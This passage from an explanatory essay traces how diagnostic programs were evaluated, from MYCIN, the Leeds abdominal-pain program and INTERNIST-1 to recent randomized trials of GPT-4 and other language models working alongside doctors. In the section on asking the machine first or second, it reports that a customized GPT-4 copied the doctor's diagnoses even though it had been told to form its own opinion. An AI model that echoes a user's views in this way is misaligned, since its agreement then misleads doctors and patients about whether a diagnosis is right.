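| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating and never failed to cover a treatable organism. Five of the seven failures in the last column concerned one patient with tuberculous meningitis, for whom the prescribers chose drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or gave no drugs. The patient had had headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, which was a subtle clue to the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues thought that MYCIN did well partly because it checked such risk factors systematically and retained every rare disease entered into it. They also credited its up-to-date rules, since one patient needed a drug combination that was recommended at the time only in recent issues of specialist journals.

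In the three cases where most judges did not approve MYCIN's advice, it had prescribed penicillin alone. One was a meningococcal infection, for which four judges had also chosen penicillin alone. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's choice. In the other two cases, most judges also preferred two drugs. Penicillin would have covered the organism in all three cases, so these judges objected to the risk of using one drug before the organism was identified.

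The county hospital's doctors had taken the opposite approach, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight. Extra drugs can cause side effects and new infections, but a doctor can stop them once the laboratory results arrive. The hospital's treatment won majority approval in seven cases, the same number as MYCIN's, and it never missed a treatable organism either.

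### How much was the lead worth?

MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found that the ten prescribers, from the specialists down to the student, differed by more than chance would easily explain, but this result for the whole group does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist.

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, rechecked the data. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that he found 15 ratings in which a judge had rejected a treatment identical to his own. In 22 more, a judge had rated the same treatment for the same patient differently when it came from different prescribers, whose identities were hidden from him. The judges may have been reacting to the doses, which they had been told to ignore. These 37 inconsistent ratings are only 4.6% of the total, but they average nearly four per prescriber, about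 twice MYCIN's lead.

Letsinger also found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. When judges disagree this much, all the scores move towards the middle, and it is hard to tell an excellent prescriber from a fairly good one.

He then scored the judges. Most of their own recommendations matched one of the ten prescriptions for the same patient, so the other judges had in effect already rated them. By this measure, the judges averaged 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because nothing stopped a judge from reading the ten prescriptions before writing his own. Still, the claim that MYCIN outperformed the doctors holds for the Stanford group and the county hospital, but not for all the specialists in the study.

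The ten cases are also a poor guide to how MYCIN would have done with ordinary patients. According to the study, a physician chose them because they were hard, although *Major Lessons from This Work* calls them randomly selected. Yu and colleagues argued that consecutive admissions might have been too similar to test either the program or the specialists. They also expected the judges to agree more often about routine cases, so MYCIN and the people it was compared with might all have scored higher on those.

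The study compared MYCIN with doctors, although the program was meant to advise them. No doctor used it to treat a patient, so the study did not test whether doctors might enter wrong answers or ignore good advice. It also did not measure what happened to the patients, who had all already been treated. Yu and colleagues said that further studies in a clinical setting were needed. They left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were.

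### Why was it not used on the wards?

The team had meant from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. By late 1978 the program ran only for demonstrations and student projects.

The builders give their fullest explanation in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book. They wrote that a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra work because the program was fully operational. They decided against the test because they expected doctors to reject MYCIN for practical reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

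To get that advice, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to about 50 or 60 questions. Many of these required laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN shared a research computer with other projects, so there were pauses between questions when the machine was busy. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that clinicians preferred to telephone a specialist and discuss the patient, which they could have done in that time.

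She would also have had to wait for the program to ask about whatever she thought most important. Backward chaining let MYCIN skip irrelevant questions, but it also meant that the program controlled the conversation. The builders had chosen it largely to avoid having the program interpret a doctor's free description of a patient, which was very difficult for software at the time. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, tried to add a way for doctors to volunteer information at the start, but his program never worked well enough for the team to include it.

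Better equipment would have solved only part of the problem. The team considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and a research machine could not have provided a reliable service anyway. Computers that could run Interlisp, the language MYCIN was written in, were too expensive for hospital wards, and nobody on the team wanted to rewrite such a large program in another language.

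Most doctors also seemed satisfied with their own antibiotic choices, although MYCIN's builders had good evidence that many prescriptions were irrational. Doctors at a teaching hospital needed the program less than others did, or at least did not want it. The builders ended up designing for doctors outside the universities, whom they did not meet from day to day.

MYCIN's knowledge was too narrow as well. A hospital would probably not have bought an expensive computer for advice on blood infections and meningitis alone. To cover more infections, the team needed specialists to write rules, but both Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford. The team also needed money, but medical funding agencies wanted a program they could send out to hospitals, and some of their staff seemed to think that copying sentences from textbooks into rules would be enough. After three years of support from the National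 Institutes of Health, only the computer science side received funding. The researchers' interests had also shifted toward computer science, because they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on those in new programs.

MYCIN's rules soon went out of date. By 1983, a new generation of cephalosporin antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and the rules did not reflect the change. The program had scored well in the meningitis study partly because its rules were more recent than any textbook, but they would stay current only as long as specialists kept revising them. A hospital that adopted such a program would have had to pay for this work indefinitely.

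This account comes from the people who built MYCIN, and blaming slow terminals is more flattering to them than blaming bad advice. But they also admitted that they had lost interest and had naively believed doctors would take up any program that performed well. The larger weakness is that they were reporting a prediction, since nobody ever offered MYCIN to doctors on the wards, where they could have accepted or rejected it.

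### Did fear of liability stop MYCIN?

Many short histories give a different reason. *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, a web article, attributes the failure to deploy MYCIN to concerns about liability and trust. It also says that the program's diagnoses were about 69% accurate and that it beat many physicians in blind evaluations. But the figure in the blinded study was 65%, and it measured how often judges accepted MYCIN's choice of drugs, not how often its diagnoses were correct.

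The builders did not list liability among the obstacles in their explanation, but they did mention the law elsewhere. Yu and colleagues named legal implications among the open questions in 1979. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that a doctor who does not understand the possible causes of an illness and the alternative treatments may be negligent. The builders used this to argue that a program must explain its advice, which physicians in their later survey rated as the most important requirement. MYCIN already gave explanations. The builders were concerned about a doctor who prescribed a drug without knowing why, and they did not describe a hospital or a lawyer refusing to allow the program.

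Liability may still have played a part. Some people outside the project worried about who would answer for a wrong diagnosis, and a hospital's lawyers might well have objected if MYCIN had reached the wards. But the project ended before anyone had to face that question, and the practical obstacles are enough to explain why. A change in the law alone would probably not have brought MYCIN into use, because doctors would still have had to spend up to an hour typing for each patient.

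### ONCOCIN and the cancer clinic

In July 1979, some of the same researchers began designing ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental cancer treatment plans. They chose this field partly because it avoided several of MYCIN's difficulties. The detailed written plans gave the team a ready source of rules. Cancer doctors also had to record each visit on a paper form called a flow sheet, so they were already collecting the information the program needed.

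Before writing ONCOCIN, the team studied how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Its programmers showed mock-ups to people with little experience of computers and revised them until everyone was satisfied. Doctors began using the program in May 1981, at first on three mornings a week and for a few patients.

The screen looked like the paper flow sheet, and filling it in took the doctor 5 to 7 minutes and replaced the paperwork. Instead of a full keyboard, she could use a pad of 21 keys with the numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone. She could enter the facts in any order and skip most of them, but not the few essential to the treatment, such as the white cell count. To avoid MYCIN's pauses, the team divided the work between two programs. While one accepted her entries, the other worked out the treatment, which was usually ready by the time she finished.

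The doctors soon found faults in the design. When ONCOCIN needed a fact that was not on the standard form, it interrupted them with a question. This annoyed them, so the team moved such questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. Doctors had always been free to change a recommended dose, but the program required a reason for every change, even when they had only rounded the dose to suit the size of a pill. Justifying such trivial changes was tiresome, so the team asked its cancer specialists for a range of insignificant changes for each drug and stopped requiring a reason within that range.

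ONCOCIN became more attractive to doctors when the team installed a printer for progress notes. A doctor who used the program no longer had to dictate a note after the visit, whether or not she wanted advice about the drugs. The quality of the printed note depended on how completely she had entered the facts.

In training sessions of about half an hour, the team told doctors that the final decision about each patient's care was theirs. ONCOCIN was there to remind them of the details of complicated plans and to collect data. This role was more modest than MYCIN's, because the patients already had a diagnosis and the clinic had already committed to a written plan. The clinic's experience is therefore good evidence that doctors will use a program that saves them work, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a machine's opinion on what is wrong with a patient. Use was still limited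 when the builders described the program in 1984, and most of the clinic's treatment plans were not yet in it.

By then the team was experimenting with another way of giving advice. The doctor would enter her own treatment plan first, and the program would comment only if it rated that plan significantly worse than its own.

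## What did other early diagnostic programs show?

In 1971, a group led by Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, began testing a diagnostic program on newly admitted patients, whereas MYCIN's builders never tried theirs on the wards. De Dombal chose acute abdominal pain, a common emergency in which the doctor must decide quickly whether to operate. A patient with appendicitis needs surgery before the appendix bursts, but in about half of the Leeds patients, the surgeons found no cause that needed an operation.

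### The Leeds program for abdominal pain

The program chose among seven explanations for the pain: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer, diverticular disease, and "non-specific" pain. A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a form, and a research assistant typed the answers into a terminal. Horrocks, McCann and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis*, describe the terminal as standing in a busy clinical department, linked to an English Electric KDF9 computer. For each explanation, the program applied Bayes' theorem:

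score = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × ...

It then divided each score by the sum of all seven scores, so that the results added up to 100%. The multiplication assumed that the findings were independent within each disease, much as MYCIN's certainty factors did.

De Dombal's group took its probabilities from patient records, whereas MYCIN's experts supplied their own numbers. To test whether experts' estimates would work as well, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, ran 472 patients through the program twice, once with figures from 600 earlier patients and once with estimates from six clinicians. The program did significantly worse with the estimates, according to Hasman's later commentary on the Leeds work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. MYCIN could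 work with rough numbers, but an error in diagnosing abdominal pain could lead to a needless operation or a burst appendix.

Hasman reports that the group also checked whether different clinicians interpreted each item on the form the same way. It dropped the items they interpreted very differently and defined the rest precisely.

In its main comparison, published in 1972, the group followed 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit over 11 months. The researchers entered into the program what the registrar, a surgeon in specialist training, had found on first seeing the patient. They kept the program's result from the surgical team so it could not affect treatment. They then compared it with the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. The program's top diagnosis was right in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), and registrars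 were right in 77%.

The senior doctors and the program also made different mistakes. The doctors wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, compared with six for the program. The group calculated that surgeons who followed the program blindly would have performed six needless operations and delayed none for appendicitis. The surgeons actually performed more than 20 needless operations and kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours.

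The comparison favoured the senior doctors, because they often saw a patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. But the program could not produce a diagnosis without a doctor to press on the abdomen and judge what she felt. In two cases the doctors could not agree on the findings, so there was nothing to enter, and the researchers counted both as failures of the program. The group compared its program to a stethoscope, which does not itself make a diagnosis, and left the choice of treatment entirely to the clinician.

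### What improved the doctors' diagnoses?

The 1972 comparison showed that the program could outperform the doctors at one hospital, but did not show whether it could help them. Adams, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986) by giving the program to more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards. By then the program ran on small desktop computers and used data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

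The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior, diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

However, along with the computer, the doctors had received a structured form for recording the patient's history and examination, and some also received regular feedback on how often they had been right. At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of these three aids.

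| What the doctors had | Initial diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| None of the three (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | At least 68% at every hospital |

Diagnostic accuracy was 11 points higher with the form alone, and another 8 points higher when the computer was added. A doctor using the form is less likely to forget to ask where the pain began or whether it has moved. The form and the program may also have pushed doctors to commit to a diagnosis. The share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%, and the researchers had counted each missing diagnosis as an error. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so the drop in missing diagnoses does not account for the whole gain.

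Adams and colleagues did not randomize patients, because they regarded the doctor as the person being educated and thought randomization would be unnatural and hard to organize. Doctors may therefore have improved partly because they knew that someone was checking their work. To guard against this, the researchers staggered the changes at the four hospitals. They reported, based on a statistical analysis, that the forms and the computers contributed about equally to the improvement, and thought it would be "facile" to attribute all of it to the computer's output. In an earlier study of the Leeds program, clinicians' accuracy fell back towards its previous level once they stopped receiving the program's output, which suggests that the output did contribute something.

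The program was much less accurate in these hospitals than in Leeds. Its top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which the doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, compared with 91.8% in the original trial. Adams and colleagues pointed out that junior doctors, rather than registrars, had collected the findings this time. Hasman adds that doctors outside Leeds understood some terms differently, and that how common each disease is varies between hospitals because they receive different patients.

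In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Graham Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals and found still lower accuracy. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the doctors in 65%. He concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His figures don't establish that, because a program that is less accurate than the doctor can still help her if it is right about the patients she gets wrong. His review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), is more persuasive. In it he accepted that patients had done better after the program was introduced, but attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some of it to feedback, and urged researchers to work on those instead.

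Few hospitals took up the program. Hasman blames the five minutes it took per patient, which is a long time for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. He also doubts that doctors would consult a program about decisions they already feel sure of. He cites a Dutch study of fractures in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct.

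### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

De Dombal came to believe that a program should deal with a single clinical problem. At the University of Pittsburgh, Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-1 to cover all of internal medicine. Myers was a former head of the medical department, famous for his skill with difficult cases. The program had a profile for each of more than 500 diseases, listing the symptoms, signs and test results that occur in that disease. Myers accepted a finding into a profile only if two separate groups of researchers had reported it.

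*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program used three ratings to score a disease. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a finding points to the disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import, also from 1 to 5, measures how important it is to explain the finding, whatever the disease. Fatigue would have a low import because healthy people have it too.

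| Rating | Points gained when a finding is present (evoking strength) | Points lost when an expected finding is absent (frequency) | Points lost when the disease does not explain a finding (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

An invented patient can be scored against the program's real profile for alcoholic hepatitis. The program adds 4 points for jaundice, 10 for spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, 10 for tenderness over the liver, and 20 for a certain abnormality in the liver cells under the microscope, for a total of 44. It subtracts 15 points because the patient has not been vomiting, as most people with alcoholic hepatitis do. It subtracts another 10 for a finding of medium importance that the disease does not explain, which leaves alcoholic hepatitis with a score of 19.

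INTERNIST-1 compared a disease's score only with the scores of competing diseases. An elderly patient may well have both heart failure and arthritis, so a high score for one is no reason to reject the other. The program treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. It accepted the leading disease once it led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Otherwise it asked for more information. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again on the rest, giving extra points to diseases known to accompany the one it had accepted.

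The researchers first tested the program systematically on 19 cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each article, an invited expert, called the discussant, reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital before learning what the pathologist found. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
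| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the hospital's doctors found 28 and the discussants found 35. The researchers had started with 42 cases but excluded 23 because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis. Excluding them was reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but it makes the program look better than it would have in use, since a doctor with an undiagnosed patient cannot know whether the knowledge base includes the disease. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

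Its most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. But low potassium helps to bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Like MYCIN, it also counted related findings twice. A patient with too much of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, in the blood usually has it in the urine as well, but the program awarded points for both.

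### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

The Pittsburgh group disagreed about what to do next. Pople began a successor called CADUCEUS, which was meant to represent how an illness develops over time, where it is in the body and how severe it is. Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that Myers gave up on this plan because the medical literature rarely recorded such details consistently. By Miller's account, Myers said that he had already put ten years into the knowledge base and did not have another hundred to give.

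Miller and Myers reused INTERNIST-1's disease profiles to build Quick Medical Reference (QMR) for desktop computers. A doctor could use it to look up a disease, see which diseases might explain a pair of findings, or get a full analysis of a case. Many of its methods also came from INTERNIST-1, but the doctor now decided how much help she wanted.

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) gives the reasons for this change. The early builders, including Miller and Masarie, had imagined that a doctor who could not solve a case would turn to the program as the ancient Greeks had turned to an oracle. She would type in the facts, answer its questions and wait for the diagnosis. A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 30 to 90 minutes, and the doctor had to describe the patient using the program's vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. In the sample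 case that Miller and colleagues published in 1982, the user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent before answering any questions.

Miller and Masarie believed that this ambition had helped keep diagnostic programs out of general use. They also thought it was based on a wrong view of the doctor, who knows far more about her patient than she can type in. In their view, she should steer the program herself, take what is useful and ignore the rest. Their article was two pages long and rested on their experience, so it did not establish that doctors could tell the useful suggestions from the others.

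### Four commercial programs on 105 hard cases

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several diagnostic programs. Eta Berner and colleagues tested four of them, DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all based on real patients. The researchers entered the findings into each program using its own vocabulary, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

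The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. But the experts considered only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list relevant to the patient, so a doctor would have had to discard most of the list. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. However, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant once they saw them.

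No program came first on every measure. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, later compared seven ways of scoring the same cases, including a simple check of whether the disease was in the program's knowledge base.

Berner's group concluded in 1994 that these programs suited physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the irrelevant ones. The study did not test whether physicians could do this, because none took part as users.

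### Doctors before and after a consultation

Friedman, Elstein and colleagues tested this in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999). They recruited 216 people at three academic medical centres, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students. Each participant listed the likely diagnoses, in order, for nine cases from a set of 36 based on real patients. The participants then worked through the same cases with either Iliad or QMR, choosing for themselves what to enter, and wrote a second list.

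Participants listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. After using the program, they added the right diagnosis in about 12% of cases and dropped it in about 6%.

After the consultation, participants who began without the right diagnosis reached it about one time in five, and those who began with it lost it about one time in seven. For every two patients who would have benefited from the consultation, one would have been worse off. Students benefited more than residents and faculty.

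These figures probably make the programs look slightly more helpful than they were, because every participant used a program on the second attempt. Some might have thought of the right disease, or rejected it, simply by rereading the case. The study also used written cases and lists of possible diagnoses, so it does not show how many patients would have received the wrong treatment. A doctor who drops a disease from her list may return to it when the next test result arrives.

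No one could have predicted this result from the programs' scores alone. In Berner's study, even the weakest program listed the right diagnosis more than half the time, yet Friedman's participants listed it in fewer than half of their cases after using a program. The two studies used different cases, which may explain part of the gap. Participants could also leave out an important finding when describing the patient, or see the right disease on the screen and reject it.

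QMR's output depended on who entered the findings. When two physicians separately entered findings from the charts of the same 154 patients, one obtained the correct diagnosis in 62 cases and the other in 56.

Researchers who wanted to know whether a program would help patients had to measure the doctor's diagnosis with and without it. A test of the software alone would not have shown that the Leeds program raised junior doctors' accuracy partly through a paper form, or that Friedman's participants sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis after consulting a program. The doctor still decided what to do, so a correct suggestion helped the patient only if the doctor acted on it.

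## Does a doctor with a machine diagnose better than either alone?

A trial of a diagnostic program can measure the performance of doctors alone, the program alone, and doctors using the program. In the 1990s Berner's group scored programs without doctors, and Friedman's group scored doctors before and after they used a program. The two groups used different cases, so nobody could compare all three.

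Suppose that, among 100 patients, doctors alone reach the right diagnosis in 70, the program alone in 85, and doctors using the program in 78. Researchers who compare only doctors with and without the program will conclude that it helps, since the doctors diagnose eight more patients correctly with it. Researchers who compare only doctors alone and the program alone will expect a gain of 15 patients, which would not appear in practice. Comparing all three shows that the program helps the doctors, but that doctors using it still diagnose seven fewer patients correctly than the program does alone.

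Many trials do not test the program alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, an article on designing research that hospitals can use, defends this choice on the grounds that regulators require human oversight and the software is meant to support a decision. It argues that the relevant question is therefore whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. That comparison is enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy a program, but it cannot show whether the doctor should have the last word, because overruling the program may add correct diagnoses or remove them. Testing the program alone on real patients also raises an ethical problem, since few hospitals would let it treat people unsupervised just for a comparison. Researchers can, however, run the program alone on written cases at almost no cost.

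### GPT-4 and six written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, reported all three figures for a large language model. In November and December 2023 they recruited 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, and randomly gave half of the 50 access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Both groups could use their usual reference works and search engines. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from Berner's 105. Nobody had released those cases to the public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

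The main endpoint was a score for reasoning. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored it out of 19. Fifteen points were for the possible diagnoses and the findings, two for the next steps, and two for the final diagnosis, so a doctor could get the final diagnosis wrong and still score well.

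The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. After adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. The researchers also ran the six cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and the median score was 92%.

Access to GPT-4 probably did not give the doctors in the trial a large benefit, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not rule out a modest one. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the true effect could have been anywhere from none to quite large.

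GPT-4's score of 92% also needs careful interpretation because it rests on 18 answers. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 by trial and error, while the doctors had to write their own, so a doctor who typed a vague question may never have seen an answer that good. GPT-4 also relied on clinicians who had already examined the patients, chosen which facts mattered and written them up. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors lacked skill in questioning the model. The doctors may also have clung to their first impressions, but the trial tested neither explanation.

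The same group ran a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which tested treatment decisions with 92 doctors, five written cases and GPT-4 again. This time the doctors with the model scored higher than those without it. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, the doctors with the model also took longer, and adding a doctor to GPT-4 did not automatically produce a better score than GPT-4 alone. The outcome was again a score on an expert checklist, and the questions had no single right answer. That may be why the model's advice helped more here, since a doctor can add a good suggestion to a treatment plan without giving up anything she already believes.

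### Asking the machine first or second

If doctors used GPT-4 badly because their conversations with it had no set structure, a better procedure should help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that had been given detailed instructions but not retrained. The model analysed the case, then marked where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the doctor's and criticized each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it before submitting her answer.

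The researchers tested this on 70 doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first wrote their answers using ordinary resources, then entered them into the program and could revise them. The cases and the 19-point scoring were the same as in Goh's trial, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
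|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4, 2023 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Customized GPT-4 asked first, 2024–25 (means) | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Customized GPT-4 asked second, 2024–25 (means) | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |

Everett and colleagues give the model's own score as 87% in one place and 90% in another. Doctors who used the model did clearly better than doctors alone, and no group scored above the model on either figure.

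The trial had no separate group of doctors working alone, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the model second. Their improvement is therefore a before-and-after result, like that of Friedman's participants, and some of it may come from looking at the case twice. The 10-point gain for doctors who consulted the model first doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing different doctors.

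The order changed overall scores by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which decide what happens to a patient, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The interval ran from about 1 to 16 points, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

When the doctor answered first, the model tended to copy her, even though the researchers had told it to ignore her list when forming its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of her initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when she had gone first, and in 3% when the model had. If the model repeats her diagnoses because she has just typed them in, its agreement is not evidence that she is right. Asking the model first avoids this problem, but she may then adopt its mistakes.

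Doctors in the second-opinion group raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered them in 12. That is about four gains for every loss, compared with two in Friedman's study. The improvement came largely from cases that would otherwise have received very low scores.

Everett and colleagues credit their procedure rather than a more capable model, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. However, their doctors were also more used to language models than Goh's were. Everett's trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the doctors with the model may have matched it or fallen several points short.

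### Harm from what a plan leaves out

Both diagnostic trials used the same six cases and tested versions of GPT-4. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The current version of the paper adds a randomized study of physicians from April 2026. The endpoint was the potential harm in a patient's care plan, covering tests, drugs, advice and referrals as well as diagnosis.

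To measure this harm, the researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether the doctor should take it. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error was worse the further the action's rating was from the middle of the scale, but it counted as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

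In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her doctor asked whether she could have the next dose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving it more slowly, with extra drugs to prevent a reaction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, an answer that contained no errors under the grading scheme.

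The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are harder to notice than a dangerous recommendation, because a doctor reading a sensible but incomplete plan sees nothing wrong.

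A single score combined the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. They correspond to positive predictive value and sensitivity, with actions in place of patients. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 90% of a doctor's recommendations are appropriate but they cover only half of what the patient needs, the doctor would score 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 64%. The researchers also gave severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones.

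In the randomized study, 101 fully qualified generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use whatever they liked, including commercial AI products. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but physicians who used AI scored below the leading models alone.

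The transcripts give more direct evidence about this shortfall than Goh's trial could. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged the supplied assistant, sending an average of 1.8 messages per case. The physicians left many of its appropriate recommendations out of the plans they then wrote, but they also included good actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each physician had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant as they had used it.

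No physician wrote such a combined plan, so the calculation gives only an upper limit. The scoring may also have favoured the models. Language models had proposed the actions on the checklist, and another language model did the grading, although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which an experienced physician may do without writing it down. The gap between physicians and models could therefore be smaller in practice, but the finding that physicians left good suggestions unused does not depend on the exact scores.

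A larger Chinese study had a similar result for cancer treatment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to plan treatment for difficult written cases with and without MedGPT Clinical Explorer, whose developers took part in the study. On a 100-point scale of how many expert requirements a plan met, physicians averaged 53 without help, 61 when they could only search the system's medical library, and 66 with the system. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having the right references at hand. The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it.

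### What simulated records leave out

Simulated health records resemble practice more closely than written cases do, because a program can request tests and choose treatments as the case unfolds instead of receiving a finished summary. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times article by the physician Rajiva Gupta, reports on a 2026 *Nature* study that tested an autonomous system called MIRA on such records. Across 311 cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

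The endpoint is the diagnosis itself, which is easier to interpret than a reasoning score. But these figures compare MIRA with physicians, so they do not show how well physicians would have done using it.

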